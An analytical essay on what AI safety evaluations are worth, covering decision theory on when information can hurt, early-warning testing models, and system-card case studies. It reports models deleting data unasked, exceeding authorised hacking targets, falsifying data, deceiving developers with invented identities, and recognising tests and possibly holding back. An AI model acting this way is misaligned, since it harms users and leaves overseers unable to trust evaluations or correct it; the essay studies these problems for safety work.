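Vague evidence does no harm by itself. Skyrms extends the theorem to learning that people can't put into words, provided that they trust their later beliefs. This means that if they suppose they will later give some event a probability of 30%, their present probability for it on that supposition is also 30%, and likewise for every other value. The clock case violates this condition because if the person supposes that they will later think the number is probably even, their present probability that it is even is zero.

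### Imprecise probabilities

A developer may be able to give only a range for the probability that a model is dangerous, such as 1% to 20%. Some decision theorists represent this state of mind with a set of probabilities. New information can then widen the range no matter what the information turns out to be, an effect they call dilation.

Wheeler gives an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. A person thinks that Germany's chance of winning the next football World Cup is somewhere between 10% and 90%. They can accept a bet on the World Cup and a fair coin, or pay 50 cents to avoid it. They win €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany loses and the coin lands tails. Otherwise they lose €1. Because the coin is fair, their chance of winning the bet is exactly 50%, whatever Germany's chance is. The bet's expected value is zero, so they accept it.

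If they see the coin first, the bet wins after heads only if Germany wins, and after tails only if Germany loses. Its chance of winning is now anywhere from 10% to 90%. A cautious person might judge each option by its lowest expected value, which for the bet is now a loss of 80 cents. They would then pay the 50 cents whichever way the coin landed, so beforehand they would prefer not to see the coin.

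A poorly understood safety test can have the same structure. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and the test is as likely to pass it as to flag it. The developer knows only that the test's chance of being right, whatever the result, is between 10% and 90%. Before the test, the probability that the model is safe is exactly 50%. After either result, it could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that ignoring even relevant information can be better because it avoids such dilation.

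Many defenders of the theorem treat such cases as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, whom Neth quotes, considered requiring that an acceptable theory never let people pay to avoid free data. The only theory they knew of that met this requirement was Bayesian decision theory with a single prior of a standard mathematical kind. The result also depends on the decision rule, and Ahmed and Salow note that some other rules for imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak version of the theorem.

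### Aversion to risk

Good's theorem still holds for someone whose payoffs reflect ordinary caution. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a further kind of caution, in which people give extra weight to the worst outcomes as such. Her theory permits a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility theory rules out, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, illustrate it with four lotteries of 100 tickets:

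| Winning ticket | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3. These preferences are inconsistent under expected utility theory, because the two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice both lotteries pay the same on those tickets.

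Buchak's calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability and each dollar counts equally, L2 is worth 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = $990.10. L1 is worth $1,000, so the person chooses L1.

Now suppose they can find out for free whether their ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, L2 is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and they switch to L2. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore gives them the same prospects as choosing L2 at the start. They value those prospects at $9.90 less than L1, so they would rather not find out.

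Campbell-Moore and Salow mention that a person might avoid this problem by making a plan before learning the evidence and sticking to it afterward. Such a person loses nothing by looking, but only because they are prepared to disregard what they see. Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might serve a person's goals but still be a poor way of pursuing the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be right even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

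But risk aversion does not make every test harmful. With the same squaring function, releasing with safeguards in the release example is worth 37.7 without a test. The 80% test raises this to 42, and the 98% test raises it to 57.6. The 80% test is worth more to this cautious developer than to a risk-neutral one (4.3 compared with 1.7) because it lowers the chance of the worst outcome.

### When others react

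Savage's argument that people can ignore what they learn assumes that nobody else is watching. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a small game in which a defender faces an attacker. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. In each cell, the defender's payoff comes first:

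| Defender | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

If the defender doesn't know the state, declining is better than guessing. Guessing gives an average of −4 against L and −3 against R, while declining gives 1 against L and 3 against R. The attacker expects the defender to decline and plays R, so the defender gets 3.

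Now suppose an AI adviser privately tells the defender the state, and the attacker knows that the defender has been told. The defender does better by guessing correctly than by declining, whatever the attacker does. The attacker therefore expects a correct guess and plays L, and the defender gets only 2.

The information itself is useful to the defender. If the attacker didn't know about the adviser, they would still play R, and the defender would guess correctly and get 4. The harm comes entirely from the attacker knowing that the defender is informed. The defender can't fix this by promising to ignore the adviser, because an attacker who believed the promise would play R, and the defender would then gain by breaking it.

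Public information can do even more damage. In another of their games, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can make a major attack, a minor attack or none. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's strength makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. If an AI knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and wants to help, it reveals a strong defender, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack, which gives a weak defender −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Mattsson and colleagues point out that committing the AI to silence in advance would prevent the loss, but that the AI cannot credibly stay silent otherwise.

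Information can also hurt in markets. Used-car buyers may refuse to pay a good car's price because they know that the dealer can tell good cars from bad. Wheeler remarks that dealers could in principle restore the market by becoming as ignorant as their customers. The act of finding out can also matter, because others may draw conclusions from it. The review *zoo of models of deliberate ignorance* covers this case.

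### Whether the exceptions hide a cost

According to Wheeler, many Bayesians think every such apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning, and that once this downside is counted, the decision is an ordinary trade-off. Wheeler disagrees. In the World Cup example, seeing the coin takes no effort, alters no payoff and provokes nobody, yet the cautious person is still better off not seeing it.

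The hidden-cost reply works well for the match and the crime novel, where looking damages something that the decision-maker values. It is also harmless as bookkeeping in other cases, so the defender in the guessing game can record a cost of 1 for being known to be informed. But if "cost" covers any way in which information might leave someone worse off, the theorem becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone decide whether to look. Such a broad definition also obscures the fact that different cases need different remedies. The defender could avoid the loss by keeping the adviser secret, but secrecy would not help Ann.

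Ahmed and Salow defend a different principle, that a rational person will make their action depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. For example, a bettor might program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of a certain metal and another if it is not, without learning which is true. The possible programs include those that place the same bet either way, so being able to choose a program cannot make the best available plan worse. This holds even for someone who avoids risk in Buchak's sense.

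A developer can apply this principle by committing to a response to each possible result before it runs a test. Gekker and colleagues advise agreeing on the danger threshold in advance, which has this effect if the developer keeps to it. The commitment protects against later overreaction or temptation, but not against outsiders who respond to the fact that the developer has tested.

### Which failures a developer could face

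There is a realistic danger that the company will misuse its own test result. In the release example, a pass on the 80% test should still lead to release with safeguards. Suppose managers instead treat a pass as permission for unrestricted release. The expected value with the test would then be 41, compared with 53 without it. If the chance of this mistake is above about one in eight, the company does better without the test, even if the test is free. A binding rule to keep the safeguards after a pass would restore the test's value.

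Attackers, competitors, customers and regulators may just as plausibly behave differently once they know that a developer has tested for something. A law that makes a company liable only for dangers it knew about is one example. Testing also routinely involves costs, delay and side effects.

Dilation is a less common problem because it requires both a test whose reliability is almost unknown and a decision-maker who judges options by their worst expected value. A developer in that position can first try the test on models whose dangers it already knows, which narrows the range of reliabilities the test could have.

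The remaining exceptions matter mainly in theory. Few release decisions depend on a predictor who foresaw whether the company would look. The clock case requires evidence that reliably points the wrong way and a person who cannot tell what evidence they have, but a developer can write down a test score and compare past scores with later outcomes. Buchak's theory matters more, since many people want developers to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But a developer that cites the theory as a reason not to test would have to show that its options and payoffs resemble the Allais lotteries, and those in the release example do not.

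## Estimating the value of a real evaluation

No one appears to have published an estimate of what a safety test on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is worth. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) argues that information about future dangerous capabilities is very valuable because companies are spending so much on stronger models, but it gives no figure. To calculate one, an analyst needs the prior probability that the model is dangerous, the harm from releasing a dangerous model, the decision rule, and the test's error rates, cost and delay.

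### Where the inputs come from

The previous model's results are the obvious source for the prior. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own records. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's. An analyst could use Astra's rate of 0.063% as a starting point for the next model.

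Basing a prior for one model on another model's results works badly when models change abruptly. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, so a prior for Astra based on Sol would have been far too high.

Some developers give their estimates only in words. Anthropic, for example, had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", then raised it to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. An EVSI calculation requires a number, and "low" might mean 1% to one reader and 0.01% to another.

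The harm is harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to average over. Bova and colleagues built their model around capability thresholds, partly because data on the harm that follows from a capability is scarce. Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds, which experts can agree on more easily. A developer can use such thresholds to run a test without estimating the harm, but can't work out from them what the test is worth.

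A rough estimate of harm may still be enough to decide whether to test. In the release example, the 98% test is worth 24. It would be worth 16 if a dangerous model did a tenth of the assumed harm, with or without safeguards, and 55 if it did ten times the assumed harm. Across this hundredfold range of harm, the test's value changes by a factor of about three and a half. The release decision is more sensitive to harm, since the best choice without a test is unrestricted release at the lowest figure, safeguards at the middle one, and holding the model back at the highest.

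Sensitivity matters more in this example, since lowering it from 98% to 80% cuts the value from 24 to 1.7. To measure it directly, testers would need models that they already knew were dangerous. Bova and colleagues examined published tests by Apollo Research and METR and found it difficult to infer sensitivity from them. METR's standard errors covered only the variation from choosing one set of similar tasks over another, not the chance that the whole method had missed an ability. Specificity is somewhat easier to estimate, because testers can run a test on older models that people have used widely without serious harm.

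In principle, a developer can write down its decision rule. Gekker and colleagues advise developers to decide whether experts will interpret the scores or an automatic system will turn them into a verdict. They also recommend thresholds that are easy to measure and closely tied to the danger. If the rule is vague, the analyst has to guess how the developer would respond to each result, including how likely the developer is to ignore it.

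Cost is the easiest input to estimate. For example, Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, with high-volume access and a view of the model's reasoning on two of them. A developer can work out roughly what three days of staff time, computing and delay cost. It knows far less about the potential harm and the test's sensitivity.

### How testing fails to give early warning

Bova and colleagues model how well a set of tests tracks danger as AI systems improve. They place danger on a single scale and use four main variables:

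- y_t is the true danger level of the newest system at time t.
- ŷ is the highest level of danger that the tests detect, which serves as the evaluators' estimate.
- r(y) is the test sensitivity rate, which describes how good the tests are at detecting danger around level y.
- y* is the threshold that policymakers care about.

The tests can miss a danger but never report one that isn't there, so ŷ is never above y_t. The probability that the estimate is no higher than a given level ŷ is:

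F(ŷ) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

The integral adds up the testing between the threshold and the system's true level. More testing in this range makes it less likely that every test misses the crossing. If the rate is a constant k and the system is d units past the threshold, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is e^(−kd).

In their simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. They compare a stronger and a weaker testing programme, whose results correspond to rates of about 2 and 0.5 per unit of danger, respectively. The estimate settles about 2 units below the truth with the weaker programme and half a unit below it with the stronger one. The next table gives the chance that evaluators never notice the crossing.

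| Where the tests are | Stronger programme | Weaker programme |
|---|---|---|
| Even coverage of the whole scale | Almost 0 | Just under 0.1 |
| Little testing above level 6 | About 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Little testing above level 6, and a threshold in that range | Over 0.8 | Over 0.8 |

The choice of tests also affects how soon evaluators detect that a system has crossed the danger threshold. If danger rises by one unit per time step and coverage is even, the stronger programme detects the crossing half a step late on average and the weaker one 1.5 steps late. Concentrating the tests above level 6 adds about one step to the delay. It also makes evaluators greatly underestimate the danger as systems approach the threshold, so governments and companies have little time to prepare.

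The paper also simulates competition between companies. Spending on new tests starts high, then falls as systems become more capable and the rewards for releasing them grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the error shrinks at first. Systems then outgrow the tests, and a large error appears just past the threshold. By then, people may have come to trust the estimates.

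Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones. Their model gives error rates but not the value of a test, because it includes neither harm nor a decision. We can estimate that value by putting the error rates into the release example, where a test with no false alarms is worth 6 if it misses 40% of dangerous models and 17 if it misses 10%. Bova and colleagues expect that some of their assumptions, including a single scale of danger, won't hold in practice.

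### Buying more evidence only where the decision is open

A developer can save money by running a cheap test first and paying for another only if the first doesn't settle the decision. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, turned this idea into a procedure and tried it on data from materials science and toxicology. They group candidates that have the same benchmark result and check whether the same action is right for every candidate in a group. If so, the user can act on the benchmark result; otherwise, the user buys another measurement.

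In the materials data, the benchmark measured predictions of formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, but the decision depended on whether a material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded a threshold. Acting on the benchmark alone gave the wrong decision for 20.3% of materials. The new procedure decided only 2.46% of cases immediately and required a band-gap measurement for the rest, which reduced wrong decisions to 0.128%.

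The procedure used about 97.5 measurements per 100 materials and, based on the error rates, prevented about 20.2 false decisions, or about 0.207 per measurement. It was therefore worthwhile whenever one measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a false decision.

The figure of one fifth is therefore not a general rule. In the toxicology data, the benchmark alone was wrong only 1.19% of the time, and a further measurement was worthwhile only if it cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a false decision. A developer would need to know how often its own first test leads to a wrong decision.

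The choice of follow-up measurement also matters. In another experiment on the materials data, adding one measurement chosen for its relevance to the decision settled 72% of cases, with false decisions in 0.54%. Adding the measurement closest to the original benchmark settled only 15.1%, with false decisions in 3.69%. A developer with an ambiguous result may likewise learn little from a longer version of the same test.

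This method is harder to apply to AI safety. The follow-up measurement revealed the correct answer, which no safety test can do. If a follow-up corrected only half as many mistakes, its break-even cost would halve. Mansouri and Arai could also learn from large sets of materials and compounds with known answers, while a developer has only a few past models and may still not know how dangerous they were.

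### Audits guided by EVSI

A developer that tests repeatedly could recalculate EVSI each time and test only when EVSI exceeds the cost of the test. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) simulated such a policy for an organisation that can send its tasks through either of two routes. Route A is the better choice if its error rate is below 14%, but only audits reveal its errors. Its error rate stays at 4% in the stable version of the simulation and alternates between 4% and 25% in the shifting version.

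The EVSI policy buys 0, 1, 4 or 16 audits for each batch of 32 tasks, whichever has the highest expected net value. Wang compares it with auditing a fixed 10% of tasks. The table shows the net value per task.

| Average error rate expected at the start | Stable, fixed 10% | Stable, EVSI | Shifting, fixed 10% | Shifting, EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, held very loosely | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.662 | 0.676 |
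| 10% | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.662 | 0.660 |
| 5%, held most firmly | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.647 | 0.567 |

With the loosest prior, the EVSI policy did worse than fixed auditing in stable conditions and better in shifting ones. With the two firmer priors, the pattern reversed. Under a firm prior that route A was reliable, the policy assigned little value to audits. Its results in the bottom row are close to those of never auditing, which would give 0.88 in stable conditions and about 0.565 in shifting ones. The policy did well while route A was reliable but failed to detect when the route got worse.

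A simpler rule beat the fixed rate in all six cases. It audited 40% of tasks when it was unclear whether route A's error rate was above 14%, and 2.5% otherwise, so auditing never stopped. This suggests that a developer should keep a minimum level of testing even when it calculates that a test has no value, because the calculation relies on a prior that may be out of date. The evidence is limited, however, because Wang simulated audits of ordinary work and used a simplified form of EVSI that did not anticipate the shifts.

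### Weak elicitation and poor stand-ins

Weak elicitation lowers a test's sensitivity. Bova and colleagues report that METR expected its scores for OpenAI's o1 model to be underestimates, because its agents had limited computing time and METR had limited time to improve the software around the model.

An evaluation's sensitivity measured on one model may be wrong for a later one, because elicitation that works on the first may not work on the second. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking every model the same questions understated this ability by up to 0.08, compared with choosing questions for each model. Some questions that worked well on one model produced near-random answers from another.

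Testers can allow for such errors by including tasks somewhat easier than the danger threshold, as Gekker and colleagues suggest. A model that nearly reaches the threshold despite hasty elicitation warrants a more thorough test.

Even perfect elicitation doesn't help if the task is a poor stand-in for the real harm. Suppose a test catches 98% of models that can write a certain kind of malicious code, but only half of dangerous models would do harm that way. If the test catches none of the others, its sensitivity to danger is 49%. With that sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, the test would be worthless in the release example.

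The gap between what a benchmark measures and what matters can be large. In an artificial data set built by Mansouri and Arai, prediction ranges that contained the true value 95% of the time for the benchmark property did so only 10% of the time for the property that mattered. In the hardest version, even perfect knowledge of the benchmark settled only 45.4% of cases, so repeating the benchmark could not have closed the gap.

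Tests of similar behaviour in Astra also produced different results. In OpenAI's test, Astra never went beyond its authorised target. The UK AI Security Institute placed it in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban on internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. A developer that had run only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra didn't have this tendency.

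### Models that recognise a test

A pass is reassuring only if dangerous models pass less often than safe ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

Likelihood ratio of a pass = P(pass | dangerous) ÷ P(pass | safe)

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. A ratio of 1 means the pass provides no information, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. For the 98% test in the release example, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.02.

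Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the whole test with some probability and always behaves well when it does. The table shows how this affects the 98% test.

| Chance that a dangerous model recognises the test | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 0.25% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Value of the test | 24 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

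A 10% chance that the model detects the test removes most of the test's value. Real models may behave the same way whether or not they detect a test, so an analyst needs to know both how often they detect it and how much doing so changes their behavior.

Models now often mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the very high setting. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Rates depend heavily on the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found suspicion in 19% of episodes with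 a single exchange but only 6% of those in which the model kept acting and receiving feedback.

These figures can miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, the share of tests they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use.

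Li and colleagues asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests. Given one test transcript and one real one, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. They treat this as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has yet established.

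The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is weaker. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Apollo Research found no consistent link between GPT-5's awareness of being tested and deception within individual test environments.

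*SayDo* offers some evidence on the other side. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Compared with a model that always acts safely, it is therefore 0.61 times as likely to produce a safe episode when it doesn't suspect a test, and 0.76 times as likely when it does. After ten independent safe episodes, these likelihood ratios would fall to about 0.007 and 0.06. Suspicion would make the evidence much weaker, but ten safe episodes would still be informative. The difference may also have other causes, such as the kinds of task that arouse suspicion, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes.

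Repeating a test helps less if the model recognises every run, and it provides little protection against a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. In one Apollo Research test, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a large apparent improvement. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

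A warning can also be less informative when the model recognizes that it is being tested, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated might take risks that it would avoid in reality. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated in the AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the results.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. When OpenAI recreated past coding tasks for Astra, it showed another model pairs of records, one original and one recreated, and asked which was real. The model chose the recreation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the recreated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Expressed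 awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better results, though unexpressed awareness might.

### Testing with and without safeguards

A developer can test a model alone or with the filters, monitoring and other safeguards it will have after release. Testing the model alone indicates what could happen if a user defeated the safeguards or a thief stole the weights, while testing the whole system shows what an ordinary user or attacker would encounter. OpenAI does both for Astra. It tests responses to challenging harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour, and tests responses to users under 18 with the relevant protections on.

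Running the same test with and without safeguards also shows how much the safeguards contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous help in 20% of attempts without safeguards and 1% with them. The safeguards then prevent 95% of the failures in that test. If the rate were 1% in both cases, the test would give the developer no evidence that the safeguards did anything.

This comparison supplies one of the payoffs needed to estimate a test's value. If safeguards in the release example left a loss of 1,000 from a dangerous model, instead of 100, releasing the model with them would have an expected value of −37, and holding it back would be better. Without further evidence about the model, releasing it with safeguards is better than holding it back only if they keep the loss below 630. A developer that tests only the unprotected model has to guess whether its safeguards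 would do that.

Testing a model only with its safeguards on creates a different risk. Bova and colleagues warn that companies may report risks only after applying safeguards, making a dangerous model appear low-risk and letting further training go ahead regardless of what the model could do without them. If the safeguards later fail, the developer won't have measured how dangerous the unprotected model is.

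## Tests whose results would not change the decision

The simplest argument against running a safety test is that the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. Such a test, like the one with 60% sensitivity in the release example, is worth nothing, so even a small cost makes it a waste.

A test has no value for a decision if the developer would take the same action after any result. This may be because the developer already takes every precaution that a bad result would call for, or because it intends to release the model whatever happens. A test is also unlikely to change the decision if it is so easy or so hard that nearly every model gets the same result.

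### Assuming the worst

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The baseline, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defending the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

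Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had clearly ruled out the relevant risks for every previous model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that a firm answer would take more detailed study. Anthropic therefore applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. The company says it could do this quickly because it had started work on the protections before any of its models needed them.

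OpenAI similarly "decided to treat" gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry, according to its *GPT-5* system card, as it had with its earlier ChatGPT agent. It did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Whether such a precaution is a good substitute for a test depends on how much it lowers the payoff from a safe model. In the release example, safeguards lower that payoff by 30, and the 98% test is worth 24, mainly because it lets the developer drop them. If safeguards lowered it by only 2, the same test would be worth about 1. Filters on dangerous biology are probably closer to the second case, since most users never ask about pathogens, although the filters hinder pathogen researchers more.

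Both companies kept testing. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, did not need ASL-3. A developer that assumes its model has crossed one threshold still has to find out whether it has crossed the next.

OpenAI still treats its newest models as High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, reviews the system card OpenAI published with those models in November 2026. OpenAI ran biological tests aimed at the High level and at the level above it, Critical. Scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. Among the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and held back. OpenAI has started to prepare for a model that crosses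 the Critical threshold, and is working out four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

Anthropic has changed its policy more. The old version specified the protections required at each capability level, as GovAI describes, and committed the company to pausing development if it could not provide them. The current version, in force since July 2026, relies on Risk Reports and includes rules for outside review. Each report must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so Anthropic needs evidence about the size of those risks even when the protections are in place.

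Assuming that a model is dangerous also makes testing its safeguards more important. Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported researcher Buck Shlegeris's prediction that developers would soon be unable to argue that their models were incapable of dangerous acts. They would then have to test whether their countermeasures could stop a capable model from doing harm. OpenAI now publishes such results. On its tests of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A bad enough result on such a test could change a release decision.

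### Releasing whatever the tests find

A developer that has ruled out holding a model back may still benefit from testing, because the results can change how it releases the model. In the release example, the 98% test is worth 20.5 to such a developer. The test is worth nothing only if the developer would also keep the same safeguards, access rules and security after every result.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that testing under these conditions can be worse than not testing, because people learn to ignore alarming results that have no consequences. When Leicht wrote, soon after OpenAI released its o1 model in late 2024, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular test results before release, and companies' voluntary commitments were often vague and rarely constrained them. Evaluators knew they had little say over releases, so they seldom recommended for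 or against one. Models therefore came out alongside worrying results that did not change how companies deployed them.

Leicht sees two ways to interpret those results. If they show that current models are seriously dangerous, then releasing the models is a scandal, and evaluators should demand that companies stop. If they are only early signs of where the technology is heading, the releases are acceptable, but the dramatic publicity gives people a reason to discount later, more serious warnings. Leicht believes the second interpretation is correct, but thinks evaluators lose credibility either way. A future opponent of regulation could point out that evaluators worried about o1, that OpenAI released it anyway, and that nothing terrible happened.

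Ignoring a test result lowers the value of later tests. A test has its full value only if the developer acts on the result. With an 80% chance of action, the 98% test in the release example would be worth about 19. If a history of ignored warnings reduced that chance to 50%, the test would be worth 12.

The argument depends on a psychological claim for which Leicht offers no measurements. Repeated warnings might instead build pressure until somebody acts. The claim also applies mainly to public results, so it gives a developer little reason to avoid a private test. Some other premises have weakened since Leicht wrote, because some laws now require tests and companies have changed release plans after seeing results.

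But the pattern Leicht describes persists. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release and found that it completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. In these attacks, an attacker plants malicious code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes invented identities to deceive developers, and in some tests carried on after being told that its targets were out of bounds. OpenAI released the model, but with safeguards that the institute's tests had left out. The finding and the release alone don't show whether OpenAI ignored the warning or dealt with it.

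Leicht proposes that each evaluation end with a clear recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. It should also make clear whether the finding concerns the present model or the direction of progress. If the evaluators would rather not make the recommendation, a neutral body that combines several results could make it. Outsiders could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

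### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Even a developer that is willing to act learns nothing from a test that gives every model the same result. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (Righetti, 2024) describes this problem in tests for biological weapons risk. Models scored among the top 1% of entrants in a biology olympiad, but critics objected that they might only be repeating facts anyone could look up. The UK institute then used questions that a search engine can't easily answer, and models did as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question. But knowing facts is different from making an experiment work, and on a test of fixing faulty laboratory procedures, models did much worse than PhD-level researchers, although the researchers had tools the models lacked.

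Even if a later model also does well on that test, a layperson might not know what to ask it or might lack the practical skill to follow its advice. Righetti concludes that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but that passing them doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. Developers respond to each success with a harder test, and Righetti fears that models will one day match experts on every available test while decision-makers still find the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

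This type of test has high sensitivity but low specificity. In the release example, if sensitivity stays at 98% and specificity is 30%, the test is worth 4.3. All of that value comes from the models it clears, because a flag raises the probability of danger only from 10% to about 13%. Specificity falls as safe models also learn to do the tasks, and the test is worth nothing once specificity drops below about 14%.

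Test scores can rise quickly. Righetti cites a rise in models' accuracy on microbiology questions from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In cybersecurity, the success rate on one type of software flaw rose from 2% to 71% with a newer model and better tools.

Righetti proposes working backwards from a test that would convince almost anyone. In a randomised trial, people without expertise would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half could only search the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months and access to a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage. If the AI group did much better, Righetti thinks experts could agree that the model posed a massive risk.

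A test this demanding may make the opposite error and clear a model that is dangerous when other people use it. One reader, who learned to use a pipette at school, objected that a lack of laboratory skill offers little protection. Many people have such training, and a terrorist group might recruit one of them or pay someone to teach its members. This reader preferred several levels of test for different degrees of danger. Another said that if both groups usually succeeded, the danger would be real but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce it. Righetti also admits that experts might disagree about what success rate should cause alarm, with 5% and 50% both possible.

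How much an ambiguous result matters depends on who has to prove what. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Righetti assumes somebody must convince policymakers a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that it is safe. Under their rule, a developer whose model succeeds on an easy test loses its best evidence of safety, so the result can trigger precautions without proving danger. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 followed this logic.

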